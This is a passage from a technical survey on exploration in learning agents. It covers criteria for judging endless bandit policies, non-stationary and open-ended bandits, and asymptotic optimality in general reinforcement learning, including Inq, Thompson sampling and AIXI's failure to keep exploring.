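The long-run average distinguishes between some policies, but it ignores any loss confined to a finite number of trials. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. An agent can play the worse arm for its first million trials and the better arm from then on, lose 300,000 in expected reward, and still average 0.9. Some losses that never stop also leave the average unchanged. If the agent played the worse arm only on trials 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, its total expected loss would grow without limit,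 but too slowly to lower the average. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021), a paper on control theory, makes the same point about physical systems, where a policy with the best average eventually reaches the best steady state, but what happens before then doesn't affect the average.

Even so, some rules that look sensible don't achieve the best average. Suppose that in the two-machine problem, B's record of successes and failures fully determines the agent's choice. Once the agent plays A, the record stops changing, so it plays A forever. It may therefore get stuck on A when B is better, and if no record leads it to A, it plays B forever even when B is worse. The agent can avoid this by using the trial number, for example to schedule occasional returns to B, or by choosing at random, as Thompson sampling does. *Some reward-penalty rules for the multi-armed bandit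 problem which are asymptotically optimal* cites a similar result, published by Bather in 1981, that no deterministic stationary rule achieves the best long-run success rate in a special version of the two-armed problem.

### Comparing running totals

A finer criterion compares the running totals of two policies. Write $V_T(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over its first $T$ trials. A policy $\pi^*$ is overtaking optimal if, for every other policy $\pi$,

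$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\left[V_T(\pi^*)-V_T(\pi)\right]\ge 0.$$

This means that for any margin, however small, there is a trial after which $\pi^*$ is never behind by more than that margin. An agent that wasted its first million trials would fail this test because it would stay 300,000 behind.

Without discounting, the running totals of two reward streams can repeatedly overtake each other. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives an example with one real choice, between the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ... and the rewards $c$, 2, 0, 2, 0, .... If $c$ is 1, the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 for the first stream and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 for the second. Each is ahead on every other trial, so neither is overtaking optimal, and the same is true for any $c$ between 0 and 2. The long-run average is 1 for both streams, whatever $c$ is. Jonsson calls the average criterion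 "unselective" and the overtaking criterion "overselective".

A compromise is to average the lead itself over time. In the example, the first stream's lead alternates between $2-c$ and $-c$, which averages $1-c$, so the agent should take the first stream if $c$ is below 1 and the second if it is above. Jonsson gives an argument for this criterion, called average overtaking. He lists five conditions that a ranking of endless streams might meet:

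- Raising the reward on some trials and lowering none makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two trials makes no difference.
- A stream that is ahead at every sufficiently late cut-off is at least as good.
- Putting the same extra reward in front of two streams does not change their order.
- Adding the same sequence of rewards to both does not change it either.

The long-run average violates the first condition. For problems with finitely many states and actions, he proves that if a ranking meets all five conditions, any policy it ranks best among stationary policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state) is also best among them by average overtaking.

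A problem with finitely many states therefore has a reasonable answer, but the ranking does not extend to all streams. Jonsson cites a proof that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that meets the first two conditions and compares every pair of endless sequences of zeros and ones. The restriction to finitely many states also matters for an agent that learns, because its state includes its posterior and there are infinitely many possible records of successes and failures.

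With infinitely many states, there may be no best policy under any of these criteria. Suppose an agent can practise for as long as it likes, earning nothing, and must then stop practising for good. After $k$ trials of practice, it earns $1-1/k$ on every later trial. Practising for 10 trials gives it 0.9 per trial, and practising for 100 gives it 0.99. The longer plan has a lower total at first, but both plans reach 891 at trial 1,000, and the longer one is ahead from then on. Any finite amount of practice is eventually beaten by a longer one in the same way, but an agent that practises forever earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would do best to stop practising after 10 or 11 trials, which are equally good.

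### Letting the horizon grow

Another idea is to solve the problem for a known horizon, let the horizon grow, and use whatever policy the solutions approach. In the practice example, an agent with $T$ trials earns

$$(T-k)\left(1-\frac1k\right),$$

which is highest when $k=\sqrt T$. It should practise for 100 trials out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million. These are excellent policies, worth 9,801 and 998,001. But the best practice time grows without limit, so the rule they approach is to practise forever, which is worth nothing.

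The same thing happens with the two machines. Suppose that, after any record of successes and failures on B, the agent considers trying B $m$ more times and then keeping it only if its estimate is above 0.6. These tries lose at most $0.6m$ in expected reward. If $m$ is large enough, B's estimate has some chance of ending above 0.6, so the agent expects to gain some amount $g>0$ on each later trial. The test is therefore worthwhile if more than $0.6m/g$ trials follow it, however bad B's record is. After ten failures and no successes, for example, trying B again can be worthwhile only if at least 370,000 trials follow.

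As the remaining horizon grows, the best choice for every record therefore becomes B. An agent that followed this limiting rule would play B on every trial of an endless run and never use what it had learnt. Averaged over the uniform prior, it would earn 0.5 per trial. An agent that never explored would earn 0.6 from A, and one that eventually settled on the better machine would earn 0.68. An agent with a known horizon also explores a great deal at first, but it can plan for the end of the run, and its average reward approaches 0.68 as the horizon grows.

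Letting the discount factor approach 1 leads to a similar result. For success-or-failure arms that share a prior, Kelly (1981) proved in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* that the optimal policy tends to the rule of least failures, under which the agent plays the arm that has failed the fewest times and, among tied arms, one with the most successes. In an endless run, the agent therefore plays each arm in turn until it fails. If two arms succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the agent plays them for an average of 10 and 2.5 trials per failure, so it spends a fifth of its trials on the worse arm and averages 0.84 successes per trial instead of 0.9. For normal rewards, Lattimore's finite-horizon index is even less useful in the limit, because the bonus for uncertainty outweighs any difference in the means and the agent always plays the arm it has tried least.

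These limits fail because the number of trials at which a rule becomes optimal depends on the record. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes a stricter requirement that avoids taking a limit. Under this requirement, called Blackwell optimality, a policy must be optimal for every discount factor above some critical value. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, but the two-machine problem does not. For any discount factor, the optimal agent abandons B after some number of initial failures, and that number rises without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so no single policy can be optimal for every discount factor above a critical value.

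### What regret theory can settle

Lai and Robbins posed the bandit problem as maximizing the expected total reward as the number of trials tends to infinity. If the arms do not change and their rewards are bounded, the growth rate of regret distinguishes good policies from bad ones without discounting or a horizon.

The rule of least failures, like the greedy rule, can have regret in proportion to $T$. A policy achieves the best long-run average exactly when its regret grows more slowly than $T$. *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2019) describes this as a first-order measure of good performance. Among policies that achieve this average, regret can still grow at different rates. An agent that plays a worse arm on the square-numbered trials does so 1,000 times in a million trials. At the Lai–Robbins rate,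 it would do so about 44 times if the arms' means were 0.9 and 0.6.

This is a good practical answer, and probably the best available for ordinary bandits, but it does not pick out one policy. An agent could waste a million trials and then follow an efficient rule, and its regret would have the same growth rate and leading constant as if it had followed the rule from the start. Bounds that hold after every number of trials do penalise such waste, but no policy is best after every number of trials. In the two-machine problem, an agent should start with A if it has three trials and with B if it has four. An agent whose run never ends has no reason to judge its policy after three trials rather than four.

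The Lai and Robbins bound also applies only to uniformly efficient policies. That condition is sensible, but adopting it is a further judgement about what counts as a good policy. Regret is measured against a benchmark, but in the practice example every plan has a better one, so there is no best plan to measure a loss against. When the arms change, the best arm may change too.

### When the arms keep changing

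In the ordinary bandit problem, an agent explores less over time because old results remain valid. If the arms change, an agent that has nearly stopped exploring can fail to notice that a poor arm has become the best one.

Besbes and colleagues allow each arm's mean reward to change on any trial, by any amount and in any pattern, as long as the changes do not depend on the agent's choices. They limit only the total change over the run,

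$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\left|\mu_{a,t}-\mu_{a,t+1}\right|\le V,$$

where $\mu_{a,t}$ is the mean of arm $a$ on trial $t$ and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their benchmark plays whichever arm is best on each trial, which is more demanding than always playing the single arm that is best overall.

They proved that for a given number of arms, the lowest regret an agent can guarantee is of order

$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

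To see why, we can divide the run into blocks of $\Delta$ trials. In each block, one arm has an expected reward slightly above 1/2 and the others have exactly 1/2. We choose the better arm at random at the start of each block, so nothing the agent learnt in one block helps in the next. If the better arm's advantage is about $1/\sqrt\Delta$, a block is too short for the agent to identify it reliably, so the agent loses about $\Delta\times1/\sqrt\Delta=\sqrt\Delta$ per block and $T/\sqrt\Delta$ overall. Shorter blocks make the loss larger, but they also use up more of the permitted change, $V$. The total change is about $T/\Delta^{3/2}$, and setting this equal to $V$ gives blocks of about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ trials and the regret above.

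A simple policy achieves this rate by dividing the run into blocks of the same order of length and discarding its data at the start of each one. Within a block, it plays a random arm on a fraction of trials of order $1/\sqrt\Delta$. On the other trials, it picks arms with probabilities that depend on the rewards so far in that block. Keeping data for longer would make the estimates more precise, but more of the data would be out of date.

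If the total change $V$ stays the same as the run gets longer, the agent can still explore less and less often. With $V=1$ and a million trials, leaving out constants, it should restart every 10,000 trials and explore on about 1% of trials, or 10,000 in total. A stationary problem of the same length with arms of nearly equal value needs only about 1,000 exploratory trials. But if the arms change at a steady rate, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the right share of trials to spend exploring no longer depends on the length of the run. For a total change of 1 per thousand trials, the same formulas give blocks of 100 trials, with exploration on about a tenth of them.

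In that case, regret grows in proportion to $T$ under every policy, at least for the worst pattern of changes. No policy can then reach the best long-run average, and growth rates no longer separate good policies from bad ones. Policies still differ in how much they lose per trial, and the agent has to know roughly how fast the arms change to keep that loss low. If it sets its exploration for a total change of $\sqrt T$ but the arms never change, the bound on its regret is of order $T^{5/6}$, although $\sqrt T$ was achievable. Besbes and colleagues suggested running several policies with different guesses about the amount of change and switching between them according to results, but they had no proof that this would be optimal.

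They also simulated two arms whose means moved up and down between 0.2 and 0.8 in opposite directions, with a total change of 3 and runs of up to 300 million trials. The policy they tested updated continuously instead of restarting. It quickly detected when the arms changed places, and it kept trying the worse one throughout. Its regret grew at close to the predicted rate of $T^{2/3}$.

### When there is always something better to find

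Exploration may also stay worthwhile because the agent never runs out of improvements. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a student who guesses the digits of $\pi$. Each day the student can give a teacher a sequence of any length. The teacher pays the student if every digit is right, and the student pays a penalty if any digit is wrong. Both amounts rise with the length of the sequence. The student can safely repeat the digits already known, or risk a penalty to find the next one.

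In the formal version, a hidden sequence of positive integers replaces the digits of $\pi$. A correct list of $k$ entries pays $\alpha^k$, and an incorrect one costs

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{\tau-1}\,\alpha^{k-1}.$$

Each entry has a geometric distribution with mean $\tau$, so an agent that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on for the next entry has a $1/\tau$ chance of success on each attempt, however many have failed.

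When $\alpha=2$ and $\tau=4$, an agent that knows $k$ entries can repeat them for a reward of $2^k$. If it tries to add another, it has a 1/4 chance of receiving $2^{k+1}$ and a 3/4 chance of losing $2^k$, so its expected reward is $-2^k/4$. Compared with repeating, exploring lowers the expected reward on that trial by $1.25 \times 2^k$. Success doubles the reward available on every later trial, however much the agent already knows.

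Arumugam and colleagues proved that an agent that stops exploring is never optimal under the overtaking criterion or a discounted version of it. Over a large number of trials $T$, an agent that stops exploring after finding one entry has an expected total reward of about $2T-9$, while one that stops after finding two has about $4T-35$. With enough trials, finding another entry always raises the expected total. Further exploration is also better with a discount factor of 0.95, because finding the next entry doubles later rewards, while the average wait for it multiplies their value by 0.83.

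They also proved that an agent that always explores is never optimal. It keeps finding entries but never repeats them to collect the reward, and its expected reward is negative on every trial. So a good agent has to alternate between exploring and repeating forever. It can choose between the two at random, or it can repeat each new list a fixed number of times before trying to extend it.

Their third theorem states that for every known run length $T$, there is an optimal policy that exploits with some fixed probability, strictly between 0 and 1, on each trial. This cannot be right as stated. Exploring on the last trial has a negative expected reward and no later use, so the agent could improve any such policy by always exploiting on that trial. The proof compares only a few families of policies, so its conclusion applies at most to those.

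The best plan for a known horizon is easy to compute if the agent tries one new entry at a time. With $\alpha=2$ and $\tau=4$, exploring is worthwhile when the trials after the present one are worth more than five times the current reward. This happens when at least seven trials remain, counting the present one, so the agent should explore until six are left and then exploit. As the horizon grows, this plan approaches always exploring, which is one of the worst possible rules in an endless run.

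Arumugam and colleagues conjecture that as $T$ grows, the best fixed probability of exploiting tends to

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\tau},$$

or 0.5 in the example. They have not proved this, and a direct calculation counts against it. If the agent explores with probability $q$ on each trial, independently of the others, its expected total is

$$\left(1-\tfrac54q\right)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(1+\tfrac q4\right)^t.$$

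The first factor is the share of its current reward that it expects to collect on a trial. The sum reflects the growth of that reward as it finds more entries. Over 100 trials, the expected totals are:

| Policy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Never explore | 100 |
| Exploit with probability 0.5 | 390,000 |
| Exploit with probability 0.25 | 9.7 million |
| Explore on 94 trials, then exploit on six | 6.4 billion |
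| Always explore | −4.9 billion |

Rare streaks of lucky guesses account for much of these figures, so a typical run would look quite different. For longer runs, the best fixed probability of exploiting falls towards 0.2, not 0.5. At any probability above 0.2, the agent can do better in the long run by exploiting slightly less often, but at exactly 0.2 its expected reward is zero on every trial. The problem therefore has the same structure as the practice example. The broader claim that exploration should not fade still holds, but none of these policies is the best.

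It is uncertain how often real problems look like this. Arumugam and colleagues suggest language models as an example, since for any response to a prompt there may be a better one that the model has not tried. Their result would apply only if responses could keep getting better without limit. They also ran a small experiment on finding the first two digits of $\pi$. Thompson sampling, which guessed both digits at once, needed up to 90 trials, while a variant that first aimed to learn one digit and then the other needed at most 20.

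### How much an agent needs to know

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, look for a more general account of problems in which learning should never stop. They ask how much information about the environment an agent needs in order to reach a given expected reward $\rho$. The answer is what they call the bit-equivalent of $\rho$,

$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb E[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

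Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ for the agent's action and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its mean reward. The mutual information $I(\theta;A)$ measures how much the choice of action depends on those facts. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits, despite the name "bit-equivalent". An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first $T$ trials, grows in proportion to $T$.

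By this definition, classical bandits are not open-ended. With ten arms, naming the best one takes at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, and no further knowledge can improve the choice. The agent may learn far more than that, but hardly any of it helps the agent choose. For example, if each arm always gives the same unknown reward between 0 and 1, a single play reveals that reward to endless decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. A bandit with infinitely many arms is not open-ended either if the arms' means are independent draws from the same distribution. After $T$ trials the agent has tried at most $T$ arms, so the bit-equivalent is at most $\log T$, or 13.8 nats after a million trials. The paper reaches the same conclusion for standard problems in which the arms' rewards are related.

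Their open-ended example works like an endless row of switches. Each switch has an unknown value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so about 16% of the switches have positive values. On each trial the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus some noise. An agent that knew the values of the first $m$ switches could turn on only the positive ones and expect a reward of about $0.083m$. There are always more positive switches to find, and an expected reward of $\rho$ requires at least $2\rho$ nats of information.

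Thompson sampling fails on this problem. In every draw from its posterior, infinitely many untested switches look good, and turning these on loses an average of about 0.16 per untested switch considered. Restricting the agent to a fixed number of switches avoids the losses but caps what it can achieve. Zhu and Van Roy instead divide the run into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the agent uses Thompson sampling on a number of switches proportional to the phase's length. They proved that the expected total reward then grows at least in proportion to $T^2$, and that the bit-equivalent grows as fast as any agent can make it.

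A problem can be open-ended even if its rewards are bounded. In a variant of the example, a curve maps the sum of the switches' values to a reward between 0 and 1. Without noise, an agent can test one new switch per trial, keep the good ones, and bring its expected reward towards 1 exponentially fast. By the paper's lower bound, an expected reward of 0.99 requires at least 7.8 nats and 0.9999 requires at least 17.0, and the requirement keeps rising as the expected reward approaches 1. This variant meets the definition of open-ended, yet an agent that stopped learning at 0.9999 would lose at most 0.0001 per trial. The bit-equivalent measures how much knowledge an improvement requires, not whether the improvement is worth having.

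The definition also excludes the digit-guessing game, the earlier example of a problem that requires endless exploration. An agent could reach an expected reward of 100 by naming the first 20 entries correctly once in 10,000 trials and playing safe otherwise, because a correct list of 20 pays more than a million. Its choices would carry only about 0.0045 nats of information per trial. Naming longer lists less often brings this figure arbitrarily close to zero, so every reward level in the game has a bit-equivalent of zero.

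Zhu and Van Roy note that their method needs a schedule of learning targets set in advance, which may make it fragile in practice. Their definition covers only bandits, where every arm stays available regardless of the agent's past choices. They leave environments with changing states to future work.

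## Endless learning where mistakes cannot be undone

In a bandit problem, a bad choice only loses some reward on one trial. In many other problems, an action changes what the agent can do afterwards. A robot that drives off a ledge to see what is below may never act again. So far, a longer run has been a reason to explore more. But when some mistakes are permanent, a longer run also means that each one loses more future reward, and an endless run gives the agent unlimited opportunities to make one.

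The usual model for such problems is general reinforcement learning, in which the run never ends or restarts. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Both can depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Traps and recovery

A trap is a situation that permanently lowers the reward an agent can obtain. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors on its first step, without knowing which is better. One door leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't go back. For any rule it uses, some arrangement of the doors makes it choose the wrong one with probability at least 0.5. In that arrangement, its expected regret grows by at least 0.5 per step. The agent learns which door was better from its first reward, but it can no longer switch. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues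 (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that traps make worst-case regret in general environments grow in proportion to the length of the run.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent can reach every state from every other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that this assumption is riskier than most simplifications. Wrongly assuming that noise is normally distributed often makes a method only slightly worse, whereas a method that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when it makes a permanent one.

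Even a reversible mistake can lose a discounting agent much of its remaining value. Suppose the agent could earn a reward of 1 on every step, but a mistake leaves it with nothing for 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 63% of the value it had left. The loss is just as large if the mistake happens at step one million, because the effective horizon never grows. If the agent became more farsighted over time, the same 100 steps would make up a shrinking share of that horizon.

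Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible up to some step and then switches to the best policy, while another follows the best policy all along. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected future value shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. Under this condition and some mild conditions on the discounting, they prove that the regret of a version of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps.

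### Optimal from where the agent stands

Without recoverability, regret is too harsh a standard, since a single unlucky choice can ruin it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, instead compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position. Let $\gamma_k$ be the weight of the reward $r_k$ on step $k$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, after the history $h_{<t}$ of everything before step $t$, is

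$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\middle|\,h_{<t}\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the total weight of the rewards still to come, keeps the value on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this division, every policy's value would shrink to zero over time, so all policies would look equally good in the limit.

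Write $V^*_\mu$ for the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap $V^*_\mu-V^\pi_\mu$ tends to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap tends to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\to0.$$

A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its steps.

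Under both definitions, an agent behind the wrong door counts as optimal from its second step onwards, even though its regret keeps growing. It gets a reward of 0 on every step, but so would the best policy from there, so the gap between them is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments that are not ergodic.

### A reward that the agent never finds

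Lattimore and Hutter considered every deterministic environment that a computer program can reproduce. They proved that for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all of them. Their proof needs only two actions, up and down.

In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down always gives 0, so the best policy is to always play up, which has a value of 0.5. A strongly optimal agent can still try down now and then, but there must be some step $T$ after which it never plays down 29 times in a row. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 29 steps of any future carry just over a quarter of the weight, so the agent's value at the start of such a block is at most 0.374. If these blocks kept recurring, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value would not converge to zero, as strong optimality requires.

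The second environment is identical until step $T$. After that, up still gives a reward of 0.5 and down still gives 0, except that down gives 1 from the 29th consecutive down onwards. The agent receives the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the higher reward. Its value is at most 0.5, while playing down from any point on has a value of at least 0.75, so the gap is at least 0.25 at every later step.

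To be strongly optimal, the agent would have to stop long explorations in the first environment and continue them in the second. An agent can sample a bandit arm at any time to estimate its average reward, but the good reward in the second environment appears only after a long enough run of bad ones, so the agent learns nothing about it from isolated tries of down.

No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, for a separate reason. Given such a policy, one can write an environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent gets nothing when it could have received 1 on every step. Lattimore and Hutter doubted that this matters much in practice, since the world is not usually built to defeat one particular agent, although an environment that contains another learning agent might come close.

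### How the discount function decides

An agent can explore for long periods and still be weakly optimal if the share of its steps spent exploring shrinks toward zero. Whether this is possible depends on how fast its effective horizon grows.

For a constant discount factor, where the horizon doesn't grow, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly optimal with probability 1. It keeps a list of all the environments in the class and usually acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts for $\log t$ steps. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon but become too rare to affect the average. In a million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts and spends roughly 95 steps on them. This exploration is slow. With natural logarithms, a burst is long enough to contain 29 downs in a row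 only after about four trillion steps, and random choices would produce 29 downs about once in 500 million such attempts.

Now suppose the weights are

$$\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\Gamma_t=\frac1t.$$

Half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$. At step 100, for example, all the steps after step 200 together carry as much weight as the next hundred. An environment can hide a valuable reward behind a block of downs that runs from some step $t$ to step $2t$. If up gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives 0.25, an agent that explored with such blocks infinitely often would repeatedly see its average value fall short by at least 1/64. An agent that eventually stops exploring can miss the hidden reward and lose at least 1/8 on every later step. So with this discount function, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal.

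Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general condition for deterministic policies to be weakly optimal, which is that the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the number of steps so far. A horizon can grow without limit and still meet this condition. For example, if the weights are $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the period that carries 99% of the remaining weight is about 940 steps at step 10,000 (9% of the time elapsed) and 9,200 steps at step one million (0.9%).

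In bandits, a more patient discounted agent was less likely to settle on the wrong arm. Here, an agent that becomes more farsighted too quickly can't learn everything it cares about, because each thorough test takes up a fixed share of its life.

### What random choice makes possible

In 2016, Leike and colleagues still listed as an open question whether a randomised policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter answered it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, provided that the agent's effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with a constant discount factor.

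This doesn't contradict the up/down proof, because the value of a randomised policy is an average over the agent's own future choices. If the probability of exploring falls towards zero, so does the expected loss, even though the agent may still explore infinitely often. For example, suppose an agent in the first up/down environment plays down on step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/29}$, deciding afresh each time. Its value tends to 0.5, the best possible. The probability of playing down for the next 29 steps is about $1/t$, and these probabilities add up to infinity. So with probability 1 the agent plays 29 downs in a row infinitely often, and there is no last block after which to hide the reward. But the agent loses a lot of reward this way, because after a million steps it still plays down 62% of the time.

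The agent must make a new decision at every step. If it committed to 29 downs whenever it started to explore, its value would drop to 0.374 at the start of every block, however rare the blocks were.

Inq replaces the fixed schedule with a measure of how much it expects to learn. It starts with a prior over all computable environments, which gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every number of steps $m$, it works out the $m$-step plan, or expedition, that it expects to change its beliefs most. On each step it may follow an expedition that starts now or one that would have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. The probability of following a particular one is

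$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information the agent expects to gain from the whole expedition and $\eta$ is a constant. The cap ensures that the probabilities for all expeditions never add up to more than 1. On all other steps, Inq takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues chose a prior that leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. If the probability of some expedition exceeded a fixed level infinitely often, Inq would complete it infinitely often and gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible. The probability of exploring therefore tends to zero. Expected information gain also tends to zero, so Inq comes to predict accurately what would happen under any plan of a given length, including plans it doesn't follow, and from then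 on the plan that looks best is very nearly the best.

The proof gives no useful indication of how long this takes. To complete a 29-step expedition, Inq must choose to follow it on 29 separate steps, each time with probability at most 1/25,230. If Inq never took the same actions for another reason, the chance of completing the expedition from a given start would be less than 1 in $10^{127}$.

Simpler exploration rules can fail outright. An agent that tries a random action with probability $1/t$ on step $t$ explores infinitely often. But if something important can be seen only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will explore on those steps only once on average in its life. A rule that explores more often can miss events that are rarer still.

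Two other agents fall slightly short of Inq's guarantee. BayesExp, which grew out of Lattimore and Hutter's work, also seeks information, but it explores for a whole effective horizon at a time whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold. The general version of Thompson sampling draws one complete environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. If the policy would earn more reward in the drawn environment than in the real one, following it exposes the mistake. The agent therefore tests only policies that would be best in some environment it considers possible, while BayesExp also investigates facts that don't affect reward.

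| Agent | How it explores | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Random bursts of growing length | The average tends to zero in deterministic environments with a constant discount factor |
| BayesExp | Planned phases, one effective horizon long | The average tends to zero if the horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | Follows the best policy for a randomly drawn environment | The expected gap tends to zero |
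| Inq | A fresh random decision on every step | The gap itself tends to zero with probability 1 if the horizon is bounded |

Leike and colleagues show with an example that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. A reward of 0.5 is always available, but the agent can check whether something better has appeared by taking two unrewarded steps in a row. It has to check infinitely often, and once it takes the first step it always takes the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, each check gives it a value of at most 0.405, when turning back after the first step would have given 0.45. Leike and colleagues didn't settle whether the agent is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal in both of their papers, but convergence of the expected gap is not enough to prove it.

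### Why AIXI stops exploring

None of these agents is Bayes-optimal, since each explores more than its beliefs about reward would justify. The Bayes-optimal agent for computable environments is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts from a prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal by showing that it stops exploring in some environments.

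Leike gives a short proof. One action always pays 0.5. The other sends the agent on a detour without reward that takes up almost its entire effective horizon, and the detours get longer over time. Suppose AIXI took the detour infinitely often. Each time, its true value would be close to zero. A Bayesian agent's predictions about its own policy's results become accurate in the long run, so AIXI's own estimate of its value at these moments would also have to approach zero. But the environment is deterministic and always matches what AIXI observes, so the probability AIXI gives to it never falls below its initial value $w$. AIXI could have had 0.5 in this environment, so its estimate of the best available value can't be lower than $w/2$. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must take its last detour at some step $t_0$.

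Another environment is identical until $t_0$, but afterwards the detour leads to a much higher reward. AIXI never discovers this, and from then on its value is 0.5 below the best possible on every step. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". An agent that discounts future rewards can also give up on the better arm of a bandit, but only after a run of bad luck, whereas here the agent is certain to stop exploring.

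Stopping can be perfectly sensible by the agent's own standard. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and a safe action that always pays 0.5. The agent thinks there is a 1/4 chance that a second action already works, in which case it pays 1 from now on. If it doesn't work, the agent gets nothing on this step and goes back to the safe action. A single try at the first step is then worth

$$\tfrac14\times1+\tfrac34\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875.$$

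Never trying is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. By the same calculation, a try is worthwhile only if its probability of success is above 1/11.

The second action may also start to work later. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/8 to the action starting to work at step 2, 1/16 to step 3, and so on, leaving 1/2 for never. Waiting a step or two before the first try would then be better still, because the action is more likely to work by then. But if the agent tries at step 100 and fails, the probability that the action will ever work is about 1 in $10^{30}$. No later try can have a 1/11 chance of success, so the agent uses the safe action forever. If the second action does start to work at step 101, the agent loses half the available reward on every step from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent has to guard against this possibility, however improbable.

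How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends heavily on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic prior" that can make an agent follow any given computable policy, good or bad. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The agent never gets evidence against this belief while it follows the policy. If this environment has 100 times the weight of the alternative, the agent expects a value of at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. They also show that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal under some prior of this kind.

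The negative result still stands. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 work on agents that learn about one another, restated it and noted that exploration such as Thompson sampling could be added to AIXI as a remedy. Any such remedy requires the agent to take risks that it would avoid if it acted on its own prior.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues (2020) examine what happens to agents that do explore enough. Their class of environments is the same as Inq's and includes ones that change over time, never return to the same state or contain traps. In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it correctly states whether the current step number is prime.

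Their main assumption about the true environment is called No Heaven. It requires that

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})<1,$$

with probability 1, so the agent's value doesn't keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, for example on every other step. The assumption excludes a future of almost perfect rewards, because an agent that could recognise such a future would have nothing left to look for.

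The "try everything" lemma concerns situations that a program can recognise from the agent's history. If such a situation occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will carry out any given computable plan of fixed length in that situation infinitely often.

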